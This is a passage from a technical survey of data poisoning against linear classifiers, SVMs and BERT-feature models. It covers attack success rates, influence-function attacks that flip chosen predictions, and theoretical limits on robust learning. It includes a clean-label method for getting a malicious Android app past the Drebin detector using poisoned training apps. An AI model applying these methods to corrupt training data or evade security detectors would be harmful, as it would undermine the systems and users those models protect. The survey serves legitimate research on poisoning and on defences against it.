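| MNIST 1–7 | 5.4 | 1,737 | 13 | 874 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 9.8 | 5,458 | 42 | 3,850 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 14.1 | 6,192 | 48 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 10.2 | 32 | 1.8 | 15 |
| Dogfish | 18.0 | 89 | 4.9 | 45 |
| Dogfish | 28.3 | 169 | 9.4 | 83 |

Reaching an error of about 10% took 42% poison on MNIST 1–7 but less than 2% on Dogfish. No attack could have produced the resulting MNIST 1–7 classifier with less than about 30% poison. This is good evidence that the dataset itself is hard to poison, but not proof, because a different classifier with the same error rate might need fewer poison points.

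The attack came closer to the minimum number of added points when Suya and colleagues aimed it at subpopulations. In the Adult data set, which records people's characteristics and whether they earn more than $50,000, they chose three groups of low earners that the SVM trained on clean data classified perfectly. After the attack, the SVM classified at least 99.5% of each group as high earners. This took between 1,866 and 2,163 added points, 12% to 16% more than the proven minimum.

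### Separation, spread and the permitted region

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for properties of the data that explain these differences. They ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression with 3% poison and no filter. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one data set, but the damage varied greatly between data sets.

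Their explanation uses three quantities, all measured along the weight vector w of the clean model:

- The separation is the difference between the two classes' average values of w·x.
- The spread is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes.
- The permitted range is the difference between the highest and lowest values of w·x that a poisoned point can have.

All three quantities depend on the scale of w, so Suya and colleagues compare ratios. The table gives the largest rise in error that any of the attacks caused for a linear SVM. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the boundary.

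| Data set | Error without poison (%) | Rise with 3% poison, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

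The best attack raised the error from 1.2% to 3.6% on MNIST 1–7 and from 2.9% to 34.8% on Enron. The clean error doesn't predict the size of the rise. Filtered Enron has almost no errors before the attack but the largest rise, while Adult has many errors and a small rise.

A one-dimensional case shows how the three quantities interact. Each class follows a normal distribution, the permitted region runs from −u to u, and the learner can choose only a threshold and which side of it is positive. Suya and colleagues proved that the best attack needs only positive examples at −u and negative examples at u. These points either shift the threshold or make the learner swap the two sides. A swap turns almost every correct prediction into an error.

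Suppose the centres are at −3 and 3 and the standard deviation is 1. A classifier with its sides swapped has an average hinge loss of about 4 on the clean data, compared with about 0.01 for the original. By their formula, 3% poison can make up this difference only if u is at least about 132. With centres at −1 and 1, a u of about 53 is enough. The swap therefore requires a larger permitted region when the classes are farther apart.

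For general data, Suya and colleagues use a version of the 2017 ceiling, with the clean model as θ. For the hinge loss, the error after any attack is at most the clean model's average loss plus η × (1 + permitted range). If the class averages lie on the margin's edges, the separation is 2, and the permitted range is about 8.7 for MNIST 1–7 and 200 for Enron. With 3% poison, the second term is about 0.29 for MNIST 1–7 and 6 for Enron. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the ceiling doesn't usefully limit the error on Enron.

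In one experiment, they also varied the permitted region directly by allowing poisoned pixels to be brighter than white while leaving the MNIST 1–7 training images unchanged. Poisoning raised the error by 2.4 points when the maximum brightness was 1, by 7.8 points when it was 5, and by 15.6 points when it was 10. Images brighter than white can't exist, but because nothing else changed, the experiment is good evidence that the size of the permitted region affects vulnerability. Replacing images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it increased the damage from 2.4 to as much as 8.1 points, but this changed both ratios at once, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of spread.

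A filter limits damage by shrinking the region where an attacker can place poisoned data. The sphere and slab rules together reduced the rise in error from 8.7 to 4.3 percentage points on Dogfish, and from 7.7 to 1.0 on MNIST 1–7 with 10% poison. On Enron, the ratio of class separation to permitted range increased from 0.01 to 0.11, but the rise in error fell only from 31.9 to 25.6 percentage points. The filter did not change how small the separation between the classes was relative to their spread.

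The Enron result without a filter also reflects loose limits on the attacker. Each word count could take any value between the lowest and highest in the data, which allows emails as implausible as those in the Spambase attacks by Costa and colleagues. But such emails don't fully explain Enron's vulnerability, because Koh and colleagues still reached 24% error with whole-number word counts and a filter.

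Adult fits the explanation less well than it appears to in the table. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios using only test points that the clean model classified correctly. With all test points included, Adult's ratio of separation to spread falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. They argue that correctly classified points are more relevant to a rise in error, because poison can't create an error where one already exists. This is reasonable, but the ratio predicts Adult's resistance only when misclassified points are excluded.

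The measured damage on Dogfish depends on whether the error is computed on training or test images. After an attack with 3% poison, the SVM's error was 6.5% on the clean training images and 31.8% on the test images. The attacker knew the 600 test images and could tailor the poison to them, which is easy with 2,048 features. This gap also matters for the 2017 ceiling, which bounds the loss on clean training data and assumes that the test loss is similar.

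### Are SVMs fragile?

These experiments don't show that SVMs are fragile in general. Suya and colleagues added 390 poisoned images to the full MNIST 1–7 training set and raised the error only to 3.6%, whereas Biggio and colleagues had reached 15–20% in 2012 with one poisoned image in a hundred. Suya and colleagues used a λ nine times larger than in 2012 (0.045 in the notation used here), but they report that their results are insensitive to this choice. The comparison is further evidence that the damage in 2012 was so large mainly because the training set was small.

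The stability bound can't explain this resistance. Ignoring the offset, it would allow 390 added images to move a decision value by about 65, even if no image had a squared length above 100. The bound also must hold for classes that overlap completely, while these digits form two well-separated groups.

The hinge loss doesn't seem to be the main cause of vulnerability either. Under the same attacks, the error of logistic regression rose by 1.8 points on MNIST 1–7 and 33.1 points on Enron, much like that of the SVM. The choice of features had a larger effect. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish photographs of trucks and ships, using features from several neural networks. The poison did less damage with features from better networks, which separated the two classes more widely relative to both spread and permitted range. The correlation between the damage and each ratio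 was −0.98. For networks trained without images of trucks or ships, the correlations were −0.66 for the ratio to spread and −0.90 for the ratio to permitted range.

MNIST 1–7 has not been shown to be safe either. With 3% poison and no filter, the lowest upper bound on error that Suya and colleagues found was about 20% for MNIST 1–7 and about 35% for Dogfish. The best known attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%, respectively, and the worst case for each dataset could lie anywhere between its two figures. These errors are averages over many test points. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) found that, for handwritten digits, a single prediction can be far easier to change than the average error.

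## How few changes flip one chosen prediction?

An attacker with a single target can tailor every change to it, and so may need far fewer changes than an indiscriminate attacker, whose poisoned examples must cause errors on many test points at once. For an SVM without an offset, the stability bound gives a lower limit on the number of changes needed to flip the prediction. Successful attacks show how many are enough, and several of them start by estimating how each training example affects the target's prediction.

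### Estimating the effect of one example

The influence function, which Christmann and Steinwart used to study contaminated distributions, can also estimate how a trained model would change if it lost one example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to trace predictions back to the training data. Let H be the Hessian of the training objective, regulariser included, and ∇ℓ(z) the gradient of the loss at a training example z. Removing z and retraining changes the parameters by approximately

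(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

For logistic regression, removing the example (x, y) therefore changes the decision value of a target x_t by about

−(p/n) · y · (x_t·H⁻¹x),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for x. An example that the model fits badly has a large p and so a large influence. The factor H⁻¹ is large in directions where the training data vary little, because few other examples resist a change there. The flipped point at (4, 4) in the earlier label-flip example tilted the boundary for the same reason.

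Koh and Liang compared these estimates with actual retraining and found close agreement for logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The hinge loss, however, consists of two straight lines and has no curvature, so the Hessian of an SVM contains only the regulariser. The formula then predicts that removing an example with a positive loss moves the target's decision value by C|x·x_t|. This is the example's full contribution at α = C, and it ignores how the other examples' coefficients would change after the removal. For a linear SVM with λ = 0.005, the resulting estimates were much too large. When Koh and Liang smoothed the corner of the hinge loss for this calculation only, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

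### One altered photograph in 1,800

Koh and Liang then used the same mathematics for an attack equivalent to the gradient attacks by Biggio and colleagues and by Mei and Zhu. They trained only the top layer of a neural network called Inception on the 1,800 Dogfish training photographs, which is the same as training logistic regression on the features that the rest of the network computes. The model classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each of the 591, they altered the pixels of a single training photograph in up to 100 steps and kept its label the same. The changes were too small to alter the image when stored with the usual 256 brightness levels.

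Altering one training photograph flipped 335 of the 591 predictions, or 57%. Altering two was enough to flip 77%, and altering ten was enough to flip all but one. In the terms used by Hanneke and colleagues, replacing one example in 1,800 could change at least 56% of all test predictions. By comparison, when Suya and colleagues attacked a linear SVM indiscriminately, adding 54 poisoned points (3%) to Dogfish raised the error by only 7.9 percentage points.

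Measured in pixels, the change was less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but measured in the features that logistic regression uses, it was about equal to that average distance. Dogfish also has more features than training examples, so in some directions only the regulariser resists a change. Koh and Liang found that the attack pushed the image in directions of low variance, and they expect such attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

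### Searching for labels to change

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, adapted the influence function to estimate how much relabelling each training example would change the target's predicted probability. Their algorithm adds up the estimated effects, largest first, until the total is enough to move the prediction across the threshold. One search takes a fraction of a second. They also had benign uses in mind, such as letting people contest an automated decision by finding wrong labels behind it.

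Relabelling a training example affects a prediction more than removing it does. For logistic regression, relabelling changes the gradient by yx however well the model fits the example, so the formula above applies with p replaced by 1. If the model gives an example's label a probability of 95%, relabelling it has an estimated effect 20 times as large as removing it. To flip a prediction about hate speech in the experiments, the search selected on average 49 of 9,632 posts to relabel, whereas the better of two removal methods selected 412. For loan defaults, the figures were 67 and 440 of 21,120 records.

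These estimates of what should flip a prediction often fail. Yang and colleagues retrained regularised logistic regression after relabelling the selected examples. The prediction flipped for 86–87% of test points on hate speech, 68–75% on film reviews and tweets, 49% on loans and 39–40% on student essays. On loans, the search found no set for 39% of test points. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction, but their results support this only for many predictions, including some in which the model had high confidence.

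One reason for the failures is that the algorithm adds up separately estimated effects. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that changing a whole group of examples can move the parameters so far that a first-order estimate becomes inaccurate. For linear models, including second-order terms brought the estimates closer to the real effects.

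### A count that ignores the learner

Gupta and colleagues consider an attacker who can change only labels and who knows that the victim will train a linear classifier, but not which loss or training procedure the victim will use. They define the robustness of a training set for a target x_t as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives x_t the label that the attacker wants. This equals the smallest number of original training labels that a linear classifier can get wrong while giving x_t that label, because the attacker can flip exactly those labels.

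That classifier counts under the definition whether or not a learner would choose it. In the earlier example with 21 training points, the clean SVM has w = (1, 0) and classifies the test point (1, 3) as positive. The classifier with w = (1, −0.5) and b = 0 also fits all 21 labels, but it classifies (1, 3) as negative. The robustness is therefore zero, although the attacker must flip at least one label to change the SVM's prediction.

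The count can also be too high. Suppose 100 training examples have identical inputs, 51 labelled positive and 49 labelled negative. An SVM with a free offset predicts positive everywhere, and relabelling two positive examples makes it predict negative everywhere. The definition by Gupta and colleagues requires identical inputs to all end up with the same label, so making a target with a different input negative takes 49 flips.

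Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether fewer than a given number of changes can flip a chosen prediction is NP-complete. They start from the vertex cover problem, the task of finding the fewest nodes in a network that together touch every link. Each node becomes a negative training example with a 1 in its own coordinate. Each link becomes a positive example with 1s in the coordinates of its two nodes and in one extra coordinate. The target has a 1 only in the extra coordinate, and the attacker wants it classified as negative.

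For a classifier without an offset, a negative target means that the extra coordinate has a negative weight. A link's example can then stay positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, which requires flipping that node's label. Flipping the link's own label doesn't reduce the number of flips, so the smallest attack gives the smallest cover. The proof leaves out the offset b. If b can take any value, the rule "positive if at least two coordinates are 1" fits all the original labels and makes the target negative without any flips. The proof can be fixed by adding all-zero examples with positive labels, in greater number than the nodes, because they keep b from being negative.

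### Bounds from below and above

For small data sets, an integer programme can find the exact count. It has a variable δᵢ for each training example, which is 1 if the classifier contradicts the original label and 0 otherwise, and it minimises

Σᵢ δᵢ subject to y_t(w·x_t + b) > 0 and yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + Mδᵢ > 0 for every i,

where y_t is the desired label and M is a large constant. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of examples. Gupta and colleagues therefore split larger data sets at random into parts, solve each part separately and add up the results. The sum is a valid lower bound because no single classifier can make fewer errors on a part than the best classifier for that part.

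The bound is often weak because each part can have its own classifier. With d features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of d + 1 points. The smallest number of parts that Gupta and colleagues report using is 20, which puts 346 of the 6,920 film reviews in each part. If each review has 768 features, a classifier can usually fit a whole part and the target without any flips.

To find an upper bound, they add copies of the target with the desired label to the training set, using one more copy than there are training examples, and train a linear classifier on the result. If the classifier gives the target the desired label, the number of original examples it misclassifies is an upper bound on the fewest changes needed to flip the prediction. They train ten such classifiers and keep the lowest bound.

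### Low counts and low success

Gupta and colleagues applied both methods to 15 data sets. They also flipped the labels that produced each upper bound, trained a new classifier and checked whether it gave the target the desired label. The table shows averages over all test points, sorted by the share of labels flipped. Some text data sets appear twice, once with features based on word counts and once with features from the language model BERT.

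| Data set | Training examples | Flips found | Share of labels (%) | Success rate after retraining | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Letters (D or O) | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Essays, BERT | 11,678 | 351 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2 | 0.33 | 87 |
| Essays, words | 11,678 | 496 | 4.2 | 0.21 | 0 |
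| Hate speech, BERT | 9,632 | 891 | 9.3 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Hate speech, words | 9,632 | 1,072 | 11.1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pullover or shirt) | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 6,920 | 1,142 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Emo, words | 9,025 | 1,559 | 17.3 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Emo, BERT | 11,678 | 2,153 | 18.4 | 0.97 | 560 |
| Tweets, BERT | 18,000 | 3,795 | 21.1 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
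| Tweets, words | 18,000 | 4,256 | 23.6 | 1.00 | 7.7 |
| Film reviews, words | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25.4 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Loans | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7 | 0.93 | 111 |

On the five data sets where flipping less than 5% of the labels was enough in theory, retraining gave the desired label for between 17% and 55% of targets. On the eight where the method flipped more than 12% of the labels, retraining gave the desired label for at least 93% of targets. For the digits, flipping 11 of 1,404 labels produced a training set that some linear classifier fits perfectly with the target on the wrong side, but retraining failed to give the desired label for 83% of targets. A regularised learner can leave a few odd labels unfitted, so a low number of flips with a low success rate is partly evidence that the learner is stable.

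We can learn little about targeted attacks from the large counts. They include all the labels that a linear classifier gets wrong anyway, and Yang and colleagues' classifiers were only 70–75% accurate on tweets. For tweets with word features, the count averaged 4,256 with a standard deviation of just 51, so it hardly depended on the target. The average count even fell on 13 of the 15 data sets when Gupta and colleagues applied a defence that corrects labels using each example's nearest neighbours, though this may only mean that cleaner labels are easier to fit.

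An attacker who knows the learner can do much better on some of the same data. Gupta and colleagues also ran Yang and colleagues' search, which uses the victim's model and loss. On film reviews with word features, it selected 67 labels on average, about 1% of the total, and gave 61% of targets the desired label. On tweets with word features, it selected 216 labels, or 1.2%, and succeeded for 54% of targets. But on the digits, it found a set of labels for only 8% of targets and succeeded for 4%, and on the census data it succeeded for 7%. Two very different methods had trouble with the digits and the census data, which makes it more likely that those predictions really are hard to flip.

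On 11 of the 15 data sets, the average lower bound is below one flip, so the true count could be almost anywhere below the upper bound. The census average of 87 comes from a minority of test points, since the bound is zero for about 85% of all test points and above 500 for 5%. Even an exact count would describe what some linear classifier can fit, not what a particular learner would predict. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives exact flip counts for an actual learner, a kernel SVM, but only when C is small enough.

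### Copies of the target with a wrong label

An attacker who can insert examples can more simply add copies of the target with the wrong label. This is a natural choice against a linear SVM because, among inputs of a given length, one that points in the same direction as the target has the largest direct effect on the target's decision value.

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) tested this attack on all ten MNIST digits. They added copies of the target image to the training data, labeled with the class the model considered second most likely. The neural networks, which had low error on clean data, tended to be more vulnerable than less accurate methods. Gao and colleagues suggest that models which fit their training data closely also fit the poisoned copies closely. They did not search for more effective additions, so their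 results show how many copies are enough to flip a prediction, but not the fewest changes needed.

The exact number of replacements can be calculated for nearest neighbours, which lets the K closest training examples vote on the label. It is half the gap in votes between the top two labels, rounded up. For example, 15 replacements produce a tie when 40 of 50 neighbours vote for the label 7 and the other 10 vote for 1. With a large K, the method still classified about 80% of test images correctly when the attacker could replace 100 of the 60,000 training images for each target, but its accuracy on clean data was slightly lower.

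Gao and colleagues also trained a small neural network with an L2 penalty or with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Each improved the network's accuracy on clean data but made it do worse under attack. This result doesn't contradict the stability bound for SVMs, which doesn't cover neural networks because their training objective isn't convex.

### Poisoned apps with correct labels

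In the attacks by Gao and colleagues, the attacker controls the labels. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, tested a clean-label attack on two linear SVMs built for security tasks. One was Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. To get a particular malicious app past Drebin, the attacker takes harmless apps that resemble it, adds about ten of the malicious app's features to each, and submits them as training data. Different apps receive different features, so from all of them together the SVM learns to treat the malicious app's features as signs of a harmless app.

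When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack succeeded in half of the 1,717 cases tested. It used 77 poisoned apps on average, or about 0.1% of the training set, and the detector's overall performance fell by only about 1%. Most failures reached the limit of 425 apps, which suggests those targets were too far from the boundary. To check that the poisoned apps would still be labeled harmless, Suciu and colleagues built real apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. VirusTotal rated 89% of them harmless, counting only those based on apps it still considered harmless.

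Each poisoned app did little damage alone, as expected from a stable learner, so a defence that rejects training examples if they individually reduce accuracy detected none of them. Suciu and colleagues suggest that stronger regularisation can weaken each poisoned app further, but the attacker can respond by adding more of them. Keeping features secret helped more. When the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the features, the attack succeeded at most 12% of the time.

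The second SVM predicted which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit, using 72 features from Twitter and public vulnerability databases. The attacker could post misleading tweets about up to 20 vulnerabilities in the training set, but couldn't add new vulnerabilities or edit the databases. Only 6% of 1,932 attacks succeeded, mainly because the attacker couldn't control many of the features.

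## Is there a limit that no learner can escape?

The attacks so far work against particular learning methods, which leaves open whether some other method could resist them all. Learning theorists have asked how low any method can keep its error when an attacker tailors the poison to each test point. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe the problem as a game. The attacker first picks the distribution that the training and test examples come from. Then, as in the definition of prediction stability, the attacker replaces up to ηn training examples, choosing the replacements to suit the test point. The learner doesn't know which examples have changed or which input the attacker is targeting. Its error is ε_adv, as defined in the discussion of prediction stability.

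The answers depend on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family's classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen. Linear classifiers with an offset have a VC dimension one higher than the number of features, or 785 for images of 784 pixels.

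### When the attacker's share shrinks

Gao and colleagues studied the noise-free case, in which some classifier in the family makes no errors. They proved that a family that is learnable without an attacker remains learnable with one, as long as the attacker's share of the data goes to zero as the training set grows. The number of examples the attacker changes can still grow, for example as √n, where n is the size of the training set.

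One of their proofs uses a simple learner. If the attacker can change k examples, the learner trains on a random sample of √(n/k) examples. The chance that the sample contains any poison is at most √(k/n). With a million examples and 100 changes, the learner trains on 100 examples, and all of them are clean at least 99% of the time. This works only if the attacker can't predict the sample. Gao and colleagues defend against an attacker who can by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their votes.

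No learner can do as well if the attacker's share stays fixed, however small it is. Gao and colleagues show this with two circles in three-dimensional space, one at height 1 with positive labels and one at height −1 with negative labels. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the test point and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane through the origin then fits every label. The tampered data look exactly like a clean sample from a different distribution, in which the flipped labels are correct. Any learner whose error goes to zero on every noise-free distribution must therefore learn something close to the tilted plane, and so it gets almost every test point wrong under attack.

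A soft-margin SVM can avoid this by leaving the arcs misclassified. Suppose it has no offset and λ = 0.1. Every point on the clean circles then has a decision value of 1 or −1, and since κ² is 2, the stability bound guarantees that these predictions won't change if the attacker flips less than 5% of the labels. But the same SVM would misclassify arcs of that size even if their labels were correct. Consistency requires λ to go to zero as the data grow, and the share of flips covered by the guarantee then goes to zero too.

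The two circles are a special case. Gao and colleagues also studied a more natural one, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a true boundary through its centre. If a test point lies at an angle θ from the boundary, an attacker can rotate the boundary past it by flipping a share 2θ/π of the labels. Replacing less than about θ/(2π) of the data is not enough, at least for a large training set and a learner that minimises the number of training errors. In high dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to any given plane through its centre. With 784 dimensions, half of all test points are within about 1.4 degrees of the boundary, so for a typical point the attacker needs between 0.4% and 1.5% of the data. These shares shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

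### Rare inputs and the dη limit

Hanneke and colleagues showed that the best possible error for a fixed share, again without noise, is of order dη. They give a learner whose error is at most 42dη for every noise-free distribution, and they prove that no learner can guarantee an error below dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

This is compatible with the two circles because the learner of Hanneke and colleagues does not aim for zero error on clean data. It takes a vote among many models, each trained on only about 1/(7η) examples, however large the training set is. The voting models can come from outside the family. For learners that must return a single linear classifier, the best guarantee they prove is 20ηd³, which is useless at 785 dimensions for any realistic η.

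The lower limit on error comes from rare inputs. Suppose the family can label d inputs in every possible way, one of these inputs is very common, and each of the others has probability η/2. A rare input then appears about ηn/2 times in the training set, so the attacker can usually relabel every copy. The other inputs don't help the learner, because the family allows any combination of labels, so the learner can only guess the rare input's label. With d = 785 and η = 0.1%, the 784 rare inputs make up 39% of all test points, and by this argument any learner has an error of at least about 5%.

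### Guessing a poisoned coin

Noisy labels help the attacker a great deal. In the simplest example there is one input with a random label, so learning amounts to predicting the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The learner sees n tosses and has to guess the next one, but the attacker already knows the next toss and can change up to ηn of the earlier ones. Without an attacker, the lowest achievable error is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

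Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. The attacker can therefore nearly always put the majority on the wrong side by changing around 100 tosses, or 1%. The learner is then wrong almost every time, but it would be wrong only half the time if it ignored the data and always predicted heads.

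Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic rule has a weak spot like this. A reasonable rule predicts heads if all the tosses are heads and tails if all are tails. The probability that it predicts heads therefore goes continuously from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1, so at some p it equals one half. The attacker chooses that p, or one close to it, so that the sequences that lead to heads and the sequences that lead to tails each have a total probability of about one half.

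The last step uses an inequality by Michel Talagrand. If a set of sequences of n tosses has probability one half, then a random sequence is within k changes of that set with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−k²/n). For 10,000 tosses and 315 changes, the chance that a sequence is too far from the set is at most about 1 in 10,000. So the attacker can almost always reach a sequence that produces the wrong guess.

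The best achievable error in this game is at most one half, and the attacker pushes a deterministic learner's error close to 1, so the learner's error can be about twice the best achievable or more. This rules out the usual goal in learning from noisy data, which is an error only slightly above that of the best classifier in the family. Hanneke and colleagues could still give a weaker guarantee, that a deterministic learner's error is at most a constant times the best achievable error plus a constant times dη.

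### Attacks with about √n changes

Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and several co-authors used concentration of measure, the phenomenon behind Talagrand's inequality, to build general poisoning attacks. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) summarise the result in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*. If a learner has any non-negligible chance of getting a particular test point wrong, an attacker can raise that chance to nearly 1 by replacing roughly √n training examples, up to logarithmic factors, with other correctly labelled ones.

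The learner's chance of error here comes from the random choice of training set, since some training sets produce a wrong prediction. Suppose that 1% of them do. A more general form of Talagrand's inequality then implies that at least 99% of all training sets can be turned into one that gives the wrong prediction by replacing at most about 3√n of their n examples. The new examples can have correct labels because honest sampling could have produced the altered training set. For 60,000 examples, 3√n is about 740, or 1.2% of the data. For a million, it is about 3,000, or 0.3%.

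This result applies to stable learners too, and the stability bound is consistent with it. In the earlier example with λ = 1/√n, the protection for a point at the margin's edge ended at √n replacements, which is about where these attacks start to work. The attacks also need a test point that the learner sometimes misclassifies when trained on a clean random sample. If practically no clean training set leads to a particular image of a 7 being misclassified, the argument doesn't show that √n changes are enough to flip its label.

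### What randomness can and can't repair

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a learner could do better by making random choices. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that it can. In the coin problem, the learner can draw a random sample of about 1/η tosses and predict the majority outcome. For η = 1%, the sample has 100 tosses, about one of which the attacker controls. One toss changes the majority only if heads and tails are nearly tied, which happens roughly one time in ten for a fair coin. The learner's excess error (its error above the best achievable) is then of order √η.

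No learner can improve on √η by more than a constant factor. To see why, let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing honest tosses with bias p, and again take η = 1%.

With p = 0.6, a guess of tails is wrong 60% of the time and a guess of heads 40%. If F(0.6) is below 0.75, the learner's excess error is more than 5 percentage points even without an attacker. The same is true at p = 0.4 if F(0.4) is above 0.25. If a learner avoids both, its F must rise by at least 0.5 between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. That range contains ten steps of 0.02, so F must rise by at least 0.05 over at least one of them.

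Suppose this is the step from 0.49 to 0.51. The attacker then picks a fair coin. If the next toss is heads, he changes a few randomly chosen heads to tails, so that the sequence looks like tosses of a coin with bias 0.49. If the next toss is tails, he changes a few tails to heads, so that the bias looks like 0.51. Either way he changes about 1% of the tosses, and the learner cannot detect the change because the altered sequence has exactly the same distribution as unaltered tosses of a slightly different coin. The learner is now at least 5 points more likely to predict heads when the answer is tails than when it is heads. Its error is therefore at least 52.5%, which is 2.5 points above the best achievable. For a general η, the rise over one step of length 2η is at least √η/2, so the excess error is at least about √η/4.

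A family with VC dimension d can behave like d separate coins. Each coin accounts for about n/d of the training examples, and the attacker can use the entire budget on the one coin that matters, where the poisoned share becomes dη. This suggests an excess error of order √(dη). The argument has a gap, because the attacker has to fix all the biases in advance and the learner might work out one coin's bias from the others. Chornomaz and colleagues close this gap by having the attacker draw each bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner.

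They also found a learner that comes close to this limit for any family. It picks a classifier at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−t·L), where L is the classifier's error on the training data and t is a constant that the learner sets according to η. Classifiers with few training errors are the likeliest choices. An attacker who changes a share η of the data can change each L by at most η, so each classifier's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη). The attacker can nudge the odds, but there is no tipping point at which a few changes reverse the prediction. (For infinite families, such as linear classifiers, the learner first uses a small random sample to pick a finite set of representatives.)

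This learner's excess error is at most 36√(dη)·log(e/(dη)), and no learner can guarantee less than √(dη)/36 on a large enough training set. For small budgets, √(dη) is much larger than dη. If dη is 0.0001, then √(dη) is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

The learner's random choices don't have to be secret. Once an attacker knows them, the learner is in effect deterministic, and there is some distribution on which it does badly. But the attacker has to choose the distribution before the learner makes its random choices, and so can't pick it based on them. Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any learner that relies on secret randomness into one with the same guarantee even when the attacker sees its random choices.

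### One correct example against a maximum-margin SVM

Blum and colleagues considered an attacker who can only add correctly labelled examples. If the data is noise-free and the learner fits every training example, the attacker can't raise the overall error much, because adding correct examples leaves fewer wrong classifiers for the learner to choose from. But the attacker may be able to choose which test points the learner gets wrong.

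One of their theorems is about the maximum-margin SVM, which allows no training errors and is what a soft-margin SVM becomes on separable data when C is very large. For any ε below 1/16, there is a distribution with a comfortable margin on which a single added example can mislead this SVM on more than a share ε of test points, on average over training sets. The SVM remains vulnerable as long as the number of training examples is below

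e^(m/128)/(768ε),

where m is the number of dimensions.

The construction uses a sphere of radius 1. All points on the northern half are positive, the south pole is negative, and the true boundary is a horizontal plane 1/16 below the equator. A fraction 1 − 8ε of the data is at the south pole, and the rest is spread evenly over the northern half.

In high dimensions, nearly all of the northern half of the sphere lies close to the equator, and the directions from the centre to two random points on it are almost always nearly perpendicular. A test point x₀ therefore has no close neighbours in the training set unless the set is enormous. The attacker takes the point on the equator nearest to x₀, moves it down the sphere to a height of −1/8, and adds it to the training data with a negative label. The label is correct because the new point is below the true boundary. The new point is also much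 closer to x₀ than any positive example is. The SVM puts its boundary midway between the new point and the positive examples, which leaves x₀ on the negative side.

For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 60 examples in 784 dimensions and about 800,000 in 2,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a full-sized set of digit images, but with 2,000 features it covers most data sets that people use. However, it concerns only one contrived distribution, in which 92% of the examples are identical and the attacker can place a point where honest data never occur.

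Other learners need far less data against the same attacker. Blum and colleagues show that if the attacker can add only one example, a majority vote over models trained on separate blocks of data needs roughly d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The exponential sample requirement in this case is therefore a weakness of the SVM. However, if the attacker can add any number of correctly labeled examples, every learner needs exponentially many examples in high dimensions, even with a margin.

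Without a margin, no amount of data is enough to protect a learner from poisoning. Blum and colleagues prove this with an example in three dimensions. The honest data are all positive and lie on the circle where the true boundary cuts a sphere. The attacker adds points on a second circle that touches the first at the test point, and correctly labels them negative. Because the two circles are mirror images, a learner can't tell which is the real boundary, and the two possibilities give the test point different labels.

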